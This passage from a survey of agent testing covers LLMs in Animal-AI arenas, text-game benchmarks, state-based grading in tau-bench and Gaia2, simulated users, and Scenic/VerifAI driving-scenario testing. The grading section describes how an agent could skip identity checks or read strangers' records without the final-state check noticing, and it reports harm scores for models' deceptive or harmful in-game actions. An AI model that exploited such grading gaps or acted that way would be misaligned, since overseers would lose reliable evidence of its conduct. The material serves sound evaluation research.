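In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the 40 tests from the comparison with children to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most earlier tests of physical common sense asked models questions about a written scene or a picture. Here, the model receives a picture of the arena and replies with short commands, for example to turn 90 degrees or move forward 10 units. It can also write down its reasoning and keeps the full history of the episode.

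The models could complete tests of this kind without special training, but the children outperformed them. Part of the difference may come from the interface. A model gets no new picture until it has carried out all the commands in its reply, so it can't correct a long move partway through or react to a reward that starts rolling. An experimenter could check this by limiting the length of each move. All three models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

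### Estimating abilities from the features of tasks

An average score can't show why an agent failed, because most tests require several abilities at once. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) propose measurement layouts as an alternative in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. A measurement layout is a statistical model that predicts success in each test from the test's demands and the agent's abilities. It estimates those abilities from the agent's successes and failures.

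They first applied the method to 68 agents from the competition and 69 simple navigation tests. Their layout gives each agent a navigation ability N, a visual ability V, a preference for one side, and a noise level for unexplained results:

```
navigation = σ(N − distance × (1 + behind/2) + bias × side)
vision     = σ(V − smallness)
P(success) = (1 − noise) × navigation × vision + noise × ν
```

The function σ converts any number into a probability, which is 0.5 when ability and demand are equal, higher when ability is greater and lower when demand is greater. The value of "behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 1 for one behind it. The value of "side" is −1 for left and 1 for right, and ν is a constant based on the agent's overall results. The formula multiplies navigation by vision because neither can make up for a lack of the other.

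Suppose an agent has N = 2.5 and no preference for either side. For a reward 1 unit in front of it, the navigation term is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. For a reward 4 units behind it, the term is σ(2.5 − 6), or about 0.03. The method lowers its estimate of N if the agent fails mostly when rewards are far away, and its estimate of V if the agent fails mostly when they are small.

Two agents with similar pass rates can have different ability profiles. Cocel passed 36 percent of the tests and ocorcoll-AI passed 39 percent. Estimated navigation ability was 0.25 for cocel and 1.65 for ocorcoll-AI, on a scale up to 5.3, while estimated visual ability was 1.07 for cocel and 0.31 for ocorcoll-AI, on a scale up to 1.9. These estimates are quite uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for ocorcoll-AI's navigation ability.

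The layout predicted results on new tests better than an agent's average did, but only for agents that passed between about 20 and 70 percent of the tests. Burden and colleagues explain that the other agents' results vary too little to leave much to predict. The formula may also contribute, because as published it gives an agent with the highest possible visual ability at most a σ(1.9), or 0.87, chance of success, while the best agents passed 99 percent of the tests.

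To check the method against known answers, the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents with particular strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 tests from the object-permanence battery. The other team, which didn't know the profiles, used a larger layout to infer them and described about three quarters of the agents correctly.

The layout's most important mistake was giving high scores for object permanence to two agents that went wherever the reward was last visible. These agents passed 99 and 94 percent of the tests. Only 36 of the 2,188 tests were blackout tests with a hidden reward, where this rule fails, so an agent could fail all 36 and still pass more than 98 percent overall. Burden and colleagues conclude that such tests need extra weight when an agent does well on everything else.

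The method also depends on the analyst to list the right features, as the maze experiments of Déletang and colleagues did. One invented agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green. The layout didn't include color, so the team reported a slight weakness with dangerous zones instead.

### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

A psychologist who tests a chick by hiding food can usually assume that the chick wants the food and can walk to it. Burden and colleagues point out that neither assumption is safe for an artificial agent, so the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Success can also be misleading, because a machine may solve a task by a method that animals don't use, as UNREAL did in visual search.

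Moving a test into a simulator can change what it measures, even for people. Children can solve real-world versions of many of the experiments behind the 40 Animal-AI tests, but they did poorly on several of the simulated ones. In the 2022 comparison by Voudouris and colleagues, the children's results formed two loose groups related to their experience with joystick games but not to their age. The simulated tests evidently measured some video game skill along with the intended abilities.

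Researchers can answer much of this objection with control arenas and converging tasks, which test the same ability but look different and allow different shortcuts. Control arenas show whether an agent can reach a reward at all. Together, the cup and blackout tests rule out two simple rules, returning to where the reward was last visible and going behind the largest wall. An agent could still pass many of these tests by combining the rules, using the first normally and the second after a blackout. Blackout arenas with equal walls on both sides would expose this, because the agent would have to use the direction in which the reward was rolling.

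A finite set of tests can't exclude every rule an agent might be following, but each new kind of test it passes makes the remaining alternatives more complicated and less plausible. This argument is weaker for agents that trained on the tests, since they could have learned a separate trick for each one. Passing is also only evidence that the agent acts as if hidden objects still exist, not that it does so in the same way as a chick or a child. Psychologists who use these tests on infants and animals are in a similar position, since they still disagree about how their subjects keep track of hidden objects.

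## Text worlds whose state can be read and checked

A text game can hide an object from an agent without pictures, ramps or a dark arena. The game describes a place in a few sentences, the player types a short command such as "open fridge", and the game replies with more text. The program keeps a hidden state, and in some games an experimenter can read all of it. Language models can play without special training, so researchers often use these games to test memory, exploration and planning.

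### A kitchen written as facts

Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, presented a program that generates text games and stores their state as a list of facts. One of their examples is a kitchen with a table and a closed fridge that contains an apple:

```
at(P, kitchen)
at(table, kitchen)
at(fridge, kitchen)
closed(fridge)
in(apple, fridge)
```

P is the player. (The paper describes the fridge as closed, but its formula lists the fridge as open.) TextWorld turns the facts into prose by filling in sentence templates, so the agent would read something like "You are in the kitchen. There is a table here. There is a fridge here. It is closed." This description doesn't mention the apple, although the state includes it.

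Rules determine what a command does. This is the one for opening a container C in a room R:

```
open(C):  $at(P, R), $at(C, R), closed(C)  →  open(C)
```

The command works only if every fact on the left is true. It then removes those facts, except the ones marked with a dollar sign, and adds the fact on the right. If the agent types "open fridge", open(fridge) replaces closed(fridge) and the other four facts stay the same. The description now ends with something like "It is open and you can see an apple in it."

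Suppose the experimenter starts the game with on(apple, table) instead of in(apple, fridge). The agent can now take the apple with one command rather than two, but it also reads about an apple on the table from the beginning. If it does better in this version, the reason could be the shorter solution or the earlier mention of the apple.

If the kitchen also has a closed cupboard, the experimenter can avoid this by moving the apple there from the fridge instead. The opening text stays exactly the same, and the apple is still two commands away. The agent sees no difference between the two versions until it opens one of the containers, so this is a fair test of whether it searches elsewhere after finding the fridge empty.

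TextWorld can also change only the wording of a game. Côté and colleagues show one game in two styles. In the ordinary style, the player has to put a "tiny grape" on a "dusty bench". In the plain style, the same objects are called "adj9 snack3" and "adj44 stand0".

An experimenter who adds the fact on(apple, table) by hand must also delete in(apple, fridge), or the apple will be in two places. The ordinary rules prevent this because taking the apple removes the fact about where it was. An edit can also make a game impossible to win. TextWorld's generator avoids this by reasoning forward from the start or backward from the goal, but a later edit requires a new check. Because TextWorld compiles each game into a program before play, the simplest way to change a fact is to build a second game, which sets the state at the start of an episode rather than in the middle.

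### Commercial games and household chores

The best-known text games, such as *Zork I* from 1980, come without a list of the facts that are true in the game world. Jericho, which Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interactive Fiction Games*, gives researchers partial access to those facts. It can fix the random seed, save and reload a game, and read the *object tree*, which records the object or place that contains each object. The paper describes no function for writing a chosen fact into the tree, but an experimenter can play to the middle of a game with ordinary commands, save there, and hand over to the agent.

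Jericho uses saving and the object tree together to find out which commands would have an effect:

```
save the game
for each command that fits a template and the objects present:
    issue the command
    if the object tree has changed, add the command to the list
    reload the saved game
```

The search is necessary because a vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred do anything at a given moment. Templates such as "put _ in _" reduce the number of possible commands to about 98 million. The procedure misses a few commands whose effects appear only in variables outside the tree.

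An experimenter can give the agent this list of commands, but that changes the task. In 2019, an agent that chose from the list averaged 10.7 percent of the available points, while a similar agent that had to compose its own commands averaged 6.1 percent. Hausknecht and colleagues call such aids handicaps and ask researchers to report which ones they use.

*Modeling Worlds in Text* (2021) converts the state of Jericho's games into facts like TextWorld's. One example records that the player has a brass lantern and that there is a tunnel in the Cultural Complex, but it also lists the tunnel, a sign and the lantern as animate. Somebody probably decoded an attribute wrongly, which is also a risk with the unlabeled bytes of an Atari game.

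ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are simpler worlds made for research. ALFWorld's tasks are household chores. ScienceWorld's come from elementary-school science, and many have several solutions. To heat something, for instance, an agent can use the oven in the kitchen or the blast furnace in the workshop. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, combined both with Jericho, TextWorld and a faster version of TextWorld in a suite of 122 games. The four worlds differ in how much they tell the agent:

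| | TextWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average solution, in commands | 13.7 | 5.8 | 41.7 | 87.2 |
| Explains why a command failed | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rewards partial progress | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Can become impossible to finish | yes | no | yes | yes |

ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every failed command, whether the program couldn't parse the command or the action was impossible. The player can hold only one object at a time, but this limit isn't in any message. Cui and colleagues found that even the best agents often picked up a loosely related object, then repeatedly tried to pick up the one they needed. The agents may reason poorly, but the message also gives them very little information. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the reply in this case to "Your hands are full" and keeping the rules the same.

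DiscoveryWorld (2024) is a simulated setting for scientific research in which agents design experiments to explain a phenomenon. It scores whether they complete the task, the steps they take, and the explanation they reach.

### Changing the words but not the world

*Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021) tested whether agents that do well at text games understand the text. It replaced the text with hashes, which are fixed codes that carry no meaning. The same sentence always gets the same code, but the codes for "the fridge is open" and "the fridge is closed" are no more alike than any other two, so people would find the game nearly unplayable.

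*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) reports that the agent, DRRN, did slightly better with hashes than with its usual language encoding. DRRN trained and played on the same game and chose from a list of valid actions. Under those conditions it only needs to recognize a situation and recall which actions scored well there, and a hash is enough for that. The 2022 paper also gave DRRN an approximate hash of the game's state as an extra input, which raised its scores by 29 percent across games. It concludes that meaning matters for some of the difficulties in these games but not for others.

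Hashes would be useless to an agent playing a game for the first time, as language models usually are, because most of its information comes from the meanings of words like "key" and "locked door". Language models showed a similar dependence on word meanings in SpireBench's renamed card game.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, varied what the agent knew while the game and its wording stayed the same. They ran language models on 25 games from Infocom, the company that published *Zork*, for up to 500 steps each. In one condition, the models also received the hint booklets that Infocom had sold to players. These are the average percentages of each game's checkpoints that the models reached:

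| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 |

For GPT-5, the hints closed a little over half of the gap to a perfect score, so not knowing how to solve the puzzles was a large part of its difficulty. The rest of the gap has other causes, which read access to the game state helps to find. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. A false memory like this can sound reasonable in a transcript, but it can be checked against the matchbook's location in the game state. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, though they only had to reverse directions that were still in their input.

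The checkpoints are a way of reading state. Phan and colleagues added them because a game's own score often rewards exploration more than progress in the story. Because a model could return to any earlier point in its session, they counted the furthest progress it reached rather than its progress at the end.

### Games the model has read about

*Zork I* has been popular for more than 40 years, and many maps, walkthroughs and transcripts of it are online, so a language model may know the solution before its first command. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that several models were trained on transcripts of the game, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept mentioning it by name in its reasoning. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tests six chatbots on *Zork I*, also acknowledges that walkthroughs may be in the chatbots' training data.

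*Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games*, a researcher's informal comparison on *Zork I*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty answer on its first move, with "RECITATION" as the stated reason. A filter against reproducing existing text presumably blocked the answer, but the text it caught may have come from the guide the researcher had supplied rather than from the model's memory of its training data.

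The models that Cui and colleagues tested did badly at *Zork I* even though their training data is suspected to include transcripts of the game, so knowing about a game is not enough to win it. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because memorized knowledge could only have helped. A model that finishes *Zork I* may have solved its puzzles or remembered the answers.

One way to even out prior knowledge is to give every player the manual and a complete guide, as the informal comparison did, but this turns the game into a test of following a guide. Another is to write a new game. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) generates long games and quizzes agents about the game's world before and after they play. A GPT-5 agent answered 32 percent of the questions correctly beforehand, using guesses and general knowledge, and 49 percent afterward. It had learned something about the world but could do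 little with that knowledge, scoring 1 in the main quest, where a human player scored 9.

An experimenter could also change a famous game so that the walkthrough is wrong. The games that models have memorized are the ones whose state is hardest to edit, but in *Zork I* an experimenter can use ordinary commands to move the lantern from the living room to the kitchen, walk back to the starting point and save. An agent that begins there and heads for the living room to get the lantern is following the walkthrough. The trip also requires opening a window and earns points for entering the house, so the control run should include the same trip but leave the lantern in the living room.

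Published rankings are of limited use for judging current models. In March 2026, Microsoft's *tale suite*, the public leaderboard for TALES, still ranked OpenAI's o3 first, at 58.7 percent, and listed no model newer than about mid-2025. o3 scored between 88 and 100 percent in the four synthetic worlds and 15.7 percent in Jericho, which pulls the total down a lot because it supplies 54 of the 122 games. If the five worlds were weighted equally, o3 would have scored 78 percent. Cui and colleagues also stopped their runs after 100 steps, when even a perfect player would have only 57 percent of Jericho's points.

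Evidence about newer models comes mostly from new games. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that in 2026 an agent built on Claude Opus 5 became the first to finish a ten-room dungeon written from scratch. On DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra won nearly all the public games. The 2025 scores on TALES and TextQuests are better read as a record of how earlier models performed.

### Grading by the final state

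The same idea works for agents that do office tasks. In tau-bench, which the company Sierra introduced in 2024, an agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools that look up or change records in a database. Afterward, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced, so no one has to judge whether the agent's messages sounded competent.

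This comparison is stricter than the usual test in a text game:

```
TextWorld:   win  if every goal fact is true in the final state
tau-bench:   pass only if the final database equals the reference database
```

A TextWorld player whose goal is to hold the apple wins even if it has eaten all the other food in the kitchen. The customer-service agent faces a stricter test, and it rightly fails if it cancels the right order but also changes the customer's address. This test can also reject good work. If the customer would accept a refund to either of two cards, an agent fails if it picks a different card from the one used in the reference.

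Neither test checks how the agent reached the result. If the task is to cancel one order, an agent that never checks the customer's identity leaves the same database as one that does. An agent that cancels the wrong order first and then restores it also leaves the same database, provided the database keeps no trace of the mistake. Looking up a stranger's records doesn't change the database either. When the correct response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state.

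Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform of simulated apps such as email and a calendar, deals with part of this problem. Its Gaia2 benchmark compares each change the agent makes with a reference list of changes, so a wrong change counts even if the agent later reverses it. The benchmark does not check actions that only read information, so an experimenter who cares about them has to examine the log.

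Some text games come with labels for the player's actions along the way as well as for reaching the goal. MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, is a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for harms such as deception. TextQuests uses an older set of labels that rate the harm of individual actions, and it adds up the ratings over a run. Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same checkpoint progress without hints, 31.2 and 30.9 percent, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7.

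The harm score is also hard to interpret, because it counts an action as harmful even if the game can't be won without it, and a model that gets stuck early has fewer chances to do harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests, and ranks models from 0 to 100. This average can't show whether a model looks safer because it behaved better or because it made less progress in the games.

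### Users played by language models

The customer in tau-bench is a language model with written instructions and, unlike the fridge or the database, has no settable state. An experimenter can set an order's status to "pending" but can only instruct the model to act impatient. No variable stores the impatience, and it may fade after a few messages. If the agent fails, the cause may be that the customer left something out.

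Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, gave simulated users something closer to an explicit state. Before each message, their model writes five items that the assistant doesn't see: a private thought, whether the assistant followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. With z for these items, u for the user's message and c for the conversation so far, the model is:

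```
P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) · P(u | z, c)
```

As in TextWorld, the text depends on the state, but here the state only affects how likely each message is. An experimenter could change a rating of 4 to a 1 and let the model write the message, but the private thought comes before the rating and might still express satisfaction. In the paper's equation, the next state also depends only on the conversation. Annoyance that doesn't show in the message would therefore be gone one turn later, much like a paddle position in Pong that the game overwrites at every step.

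Naous and colleagues trained their models on about 130,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For a test on 9,484 further user messages, they measured two things. *Feedback accuracy* is how well the simulator's criticisms coincide with those of the real users, as an F1 score, which falls both for missed criticisms and for unfounded ones. *Realism* is how closely ten statistics of the simulator's language match those of human messages, with 1 as a perfect match. They then trained a mid-sized model with different parts of the state:

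| Contents of the state | Feedback accuracy | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 76.4 | 0.80 |
| Thought only | 71.2 | 0.83 |
| Rating and thought | 71.0 | 0.81 |
| Everything except the rating | 70.9 | 0.83 |
| Everything except the thought | 68.2 | 0.85 |
| All five items | 73.0 | 0.86 |

The researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and realism because the rating-only model was the most accurate and the least realistic. But among the other five models in the table, the one with the complete state did best on both measures, so realism doesn't always come at the expense of accuracy.

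The accuracy figures also depend on another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversations contained no ratings or private thoughts, so Gemini wrote them after reading what each user said next, and the simulators learned from these estimates of what users felt. Gemini also classified which of the simulators' messages were criticisms. In a separate set of 909 conversations, people had rated the assistant themselves. The trained simulators' average ratings correlated at about 0.4 with those human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models that Naous and colleagues had only instructed to act as users.

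A scripted customer is safer for a controlled experiment when the script can cover what the agent might ask, because the experimenter knows exactly what the customer wants and when the customer will complain. A customer played by a language model can answer unforeseen questions, but the experimenter has to run each condition many times and read the conversations to find cases where the customer, not the agent, made the mistake.

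## Describing driving tests as probability distributions

An experimenter can move an apple from the fridge to the cupboard and compare two games that differ in one fact, but one such comparison is rarely enough to test a self-driving car. A simulated car that brakes in time for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a stopped van may still hit the pedestrian if they step out half a second later or if the van is three meters closer. The experimenter therefore wants many scenes that all contain a pedestrian hidden by a van but vary in everything else.

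Ničković (2026) points out in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* that testing every driving situation on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. Engineers who test in simulation describe a scenario at four levels of detail. A *functional* scenario is a sentence in plain words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from the far side of a van". An *abstract* scenario states the same relations formally. A *logical* scenario adds ranges, such as a van between 15 and 40 meters ahead, and a *concrete* scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. A scenario program is a logical scenario with a probability distribution over the ranges, so a computer can draw as many concrete scenes from it as the experimenter needs.

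### A van, a pedestrian and a stop line

Scenic, which Fremont and Yue (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced, is a language for writing scenario programs. It looks much like Python. Here is an invented example in slightly simplified notation, with distances in meters:

```
behavior StepOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 12:
        wait                                     # stand still
    do CrossStreet()

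ego = Car behind stopLine by Range(20, 60),      # the car under test
      with behavior DriverUnderTest()
van = Truck ahead of ego by Range(15, 40)        # stopped in the lane
ped = Pedestrian ahead of van by Range(1, 3),    # hidden by the van
      with behavior StepOut()

require (distance from ego to stopLine) - (distance from ego to van) > 10
```

Scenic reserves the name *ego* for the object from whose viewpoint the simulator renders images. Each *Range* is a uniform distribution. The program places the van relative to the car and the pedestrian relative to the van, so the experimenter never has to calculate coordinates. According to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), Scenic can also choose vehicle models, colors and other attributes at random when the program doesn't specify them.

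The behavior at the top makes the pedestrian start to cross when the car is 12 meters away, whatever the car's speed. If two driving systems approach at different speeds, the pedestrian therefore starts crossing at the same distance from each car but at different times. An experimenter who wants the same time for both has to write a different behavior.

The last line is a hard requirement, so every scene must place the van more than 10 meters before the stop line. Scenic also has soft requirements, which only have to hold with a stated probability, such as 90 percent.

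### What rejection costs

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws a value for every random quantity, checks that the scene meets the requirements and that no objects overlap, and starts again if a check fails.

Discarding scenes changes the distribution. If the vehicles are treated as points, a van 15 meters ahead of the car passes the requirement in the example 87.5 percent of the time, and a van 40 meters ahead 25 percent of the time. The accepted scenes therefore contain the shortest gap 3.5 times as often as the longest, although the program appears to make all gaps equally likely. Discarding edits in CausalWorld can introduce the same kind of bias.

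The example accepts about 56 percent of its draws. The average number of draws per scene is 1 divided by the acceptance rate, so the example needs fewer than two. If an experimenter adds three independent requirements, each satisfied by only one draw in 50, their combined acceptance rate is 1 in 125,000. At a millisecond per draw, one scene then takes about two minutes and 10,000 scenes take two weeks.

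Scenic can reduce the number of rejected scenes by ruling out some impossible positions in advance. The experimenter can often reduce it further by rewriting the program. If a van should be about 10 meters from the stop line, placing the van relative to the line and the car relative to the van works better than drawing both positions from wide ranges until they match. The rewritten program may give the scenes different probabilities, though. Ničković's RoadLogic uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for values that satisfy a list of logical rules. A solver can find rare combinations without drawing thousands of failures, but its solutions aren't automatically a fair sample.

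The first version of Scenic described still scenes. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) shows behaviors, including interrupts, that were added later. In its example, a car follows its lane until an object comes within a safety distance, and then a collision-avoidance behavior takes over. The journal paper, also called *Scenic* (2020), describes how to combine several scenarios into a more complex one.

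*GzScenic* (2021) noted that Scenic still treated objects as boxes and couldn't arrange them in three dimensions. Version 3 (2023) added three-dimensional shapes, a check for whether one object hides another, and requirements about the order of events. This matters for the hidden pedestrian, because a tall van blocks the view and a low sports car may not.

### A numerical margin for every run

Most random scenes are uneventful. To find dangerous ones sooner, an experimenter can use VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined with Scenic. The experimenter first writes the safety requirement in a formal language. In their study, the center of the car had to stay more than 2.5 meters from the center of the pedestrian at every moment. This gives each run a margin:

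```
safe    if  distance(t) > 2.5 at every time t
margin  =   (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5
```

A run whose smallest distance is 2.23 meters has a margin of −0.27 and is unsafe. One with a smallest distance of 5.95 meters has a margin of 3.45.

A verdict of safe or unsafe gives a search almost no guidance until it finds a failure. The margin shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing. VerifAI's samplers range from plain random sampling to optimization methods that use earlier margins to choose the next scene. For example, if a shorter gap to the van lowered the margin, an optimization method would try more short gaps.

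### Steering a simulator by its seeds

Searching for the lowest margin can turn up failures that hardly matter. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid every such collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. They call each random influence on the world a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. With x for a disturbance and s for the simulator's state, they want the run that does this:

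```
maximize    p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · p(x_2 | s_2) · ...
subject to  the run ends in a failure
```

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances, so it plays against the system under test. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. At the end, it receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed one. Adding logarithms ranks runs in the same order as multiplying probabilities. (The paper attributes this to the convexity of the logarithm, which is in fact concave. The ranking stays the same because the logarithm always increases.)

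The bonus for a collision has to be large. Suppose one run ends in a collision and its logarithms add up to −20, while another misses by 5 meters and its logarithms add up to −3. Without a bonus, the near miss scores higher, at −8 (−3 minus the 5-meter distance) against −20. A bonus of 100 raises the collision's score to 80, which puts it ahead of the near miss.

This version of the method requires a simulator that lets the agent see the state and set the disturbances. Lee and colleagues also had to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible midair collisions. They received the prototype as a compiled program with hidden state and could control it only through its random-number generator.

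The search gives the simulator a new seed at every step. The simulator uses it to draw a disturbance, moves forward, and returns the disturbance's probability, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one. Similar seeds don't produce similar disturbances, so the search can't make a gust slightly stronger by changing the seed slightly. But it can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there, and then try a different one. A tree search does this repeatedly, making more attempts from the opening sequences of seeds that have earned the highest rewards.

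A single seed at the start of an episode gives an experimenter very little control, as Procgen's level numbers show. Setting a seed at every step lets the experimenter search the futures that the simulator can generate, provided all its random choices use the seeded generator. Seeds still can't replace write access, because an experimenter can't use them to put a named object in a chosen position or create an unreachable state.

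Lee and colleagues also run two simulators in parallel to find cases in which a new system fails and an older one doesn't. They used this method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. A list of such cases is more useful to developers than a list of situations in which any system would fail.

### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

Suppose a driving system fails in one of every 10,000 scenes that a scenario program generates. A thousand random scenes would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no failures. A guided sampler might find 300 failures in a thousand runs by repeatedly choosing one dangerous combination of speed and distance, but that 30 percent failure rate would depend mainly on the sampler.

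An experimenter can correct for this by weighting each run. Write p for a scene's probability under the scenario program, q for its probability under the guided sampler, and N for the number of runs:

```
failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ over failed runs of p(scene) / q(scene)
```

If the dangerous combination has a probability of 1/3,000 in the program's distribution and the sampler always chooses it, each failure has a weight of 1/3,000. The estimate is 0.3 × 1/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation works only if the experimenter knows q, which is hard to calculate for many optimization methods. The estimate also leaves out failures in any region the sampler never reached. Lee and colleagues therefore write that such methods generally can't prove the absence of failures.

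The most likely failure has the same limitation, because its probability may be tiny while thousands of slightly less likely failures together account for most of the risk.

Even unguided sampling measures the failure rate only for the scenes the program describes. If the program makes hesitating pedestrians ten times as common as they are on the road, the measured failure rate may be far too high.

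### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont and colleagues tested whether dangerous cases from a simulator are also dangerous for a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, controlled the car in the simulator and on the track. The car turned right at an intersection where a pedestrian paused briefly while crossing.

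The Scenic program fixed the starting positions and varied three quantities: the delay before the pedestrian started walking (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before pausing (4 to 7 meters), and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases violated the 2.5-meter requirement. VerifAI sampled directly from the program, so this is a fair estimate of the failure rate for these ranges. It doesn't estimate the failure rate in real traffic, where the lengths of pedestrians' pauses aren't uniformly distributed.

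The researchers picked seven cases and ran each several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but near unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator and the track therefore agreed in 5 of 8 runs for unsafe cases and in 14 of 15 for safe ones. One of the five unsafe runs was a collision with the dummy. If the simulator's verdict had been unrelated to the results on the track, a split this uneven would have occurred less than 1 percent of the time. (This treats repeated runs of the same case as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.)

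The exact percentages are much less certain. With eight runs, an agreement of 62.5 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 91 percent, and those runs cover only two unsafe cases. Agreement on safe cases is also easier, because nearly all the simulated cases were safe. Track tests of cases drawn at random from the program would have helped measure how many more failures the simulator's selection finds.

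A comfortable margin in simulation did not guarantee safety on the track. The only case that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track had a simulated margin of 3.35 meters, larger than the 2.95 meters of a case in the safest group. But small changes to the delay or walking distance in the 3.35-meter case led to unsafe simulated runs. When a real test can't reproduce a case's settings exactly, the margins of neighboring cases may be as important as its own.

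The equipment was one reason the track runs varied. The platform that pulled the dummy couldn't react to the car's distance, so the researchers defined its start by a delay and triggered it by hand after a countdown. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters over five runs, compared with 4.8 meters in simulation.

To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual settings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in position or timing. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 meters or seconds, and from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences between identical simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers concluded that their simulation was good enough to find cases worth testing but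 not to guarantee anything about the real car.

They also replayed the unsafe track runs to find the likely causes. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other runs, it alternated between yielding and trying to go first, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They diagnosed only the track runs, so a case that was unsafe in both settings may have had different causes in each.

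Setting up the track tests took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. Choosing the runs in advance can therefore save a lot of work, even if only some simulated failures carry over to the track. The study covers one intersection, one driving system and one simulator, and using another simulator might have led to different test cases.

### From a crash report to a program

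Scenario programs are a natural way to describe accidents because crash reports usually leave out exact distances and speeds, and a program can give a range for each instead of a single made-up value. ScenicNL, a 2024 system, uses several language models, a compiler and a simulator to turn reports of self-driving car crashes in California into Scenic programs. *David vs. Goliath* compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic code for driving scenarios.

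A compiler can't detect when a valid program describes the wrong scene. Suppose a witness reports that a pedestrian "stepped out from behind a van", meaning from the side the driver couldn't see. In Scenic, *behind van* means at the van's rear, which puts the pedestrian between the van and the approaching car, in plain view. The program would run without errors, and the driving system would probably pass the test. To catch such mistakes, an experimenter can add a separate check to every scene, such as one that tests whether the van hides the pedestrian at the start.

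Crash reports also can't supply the distribution needed to estimate a failure rate. They omit most of the times the same situation ended well, so a program based on them can generate difficult tests but doesn't sample ordinary driving.

OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry body ASAM, lets companies exchange scenarios and use them in different simulators. Fremont and colleagues described it in 2020 as an XML file format for what moves in a driving simulation. The standard now also includes OpenSCENARIO DSL, a higher-level language in which an engineer can state what has to happen without specifying every path. Ničković's RoadLogic starts from scenarios written in this language.

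### What UN rules ask of simulation evidence

In June 2026, a UN forum approved identical rules for automated driving under two international agreements. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, each country decides how to apply them. The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others. It was still a draft in early December 2026. According to a July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

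Manufacturers have to submit a safety case, according to the summary of the January draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but the rules don't set a maximum failure rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and authorities can ask for more tests if they doubt it.

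A simulator doesn't have to reach a fixed level of realism. A June amendment, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the purpose of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, adds that they must estimate numerical errors and explain differences between simulated and real results. London works for a company that sells driving simulators, but the 2020 track study shows why manufacturers need to explain these differences.

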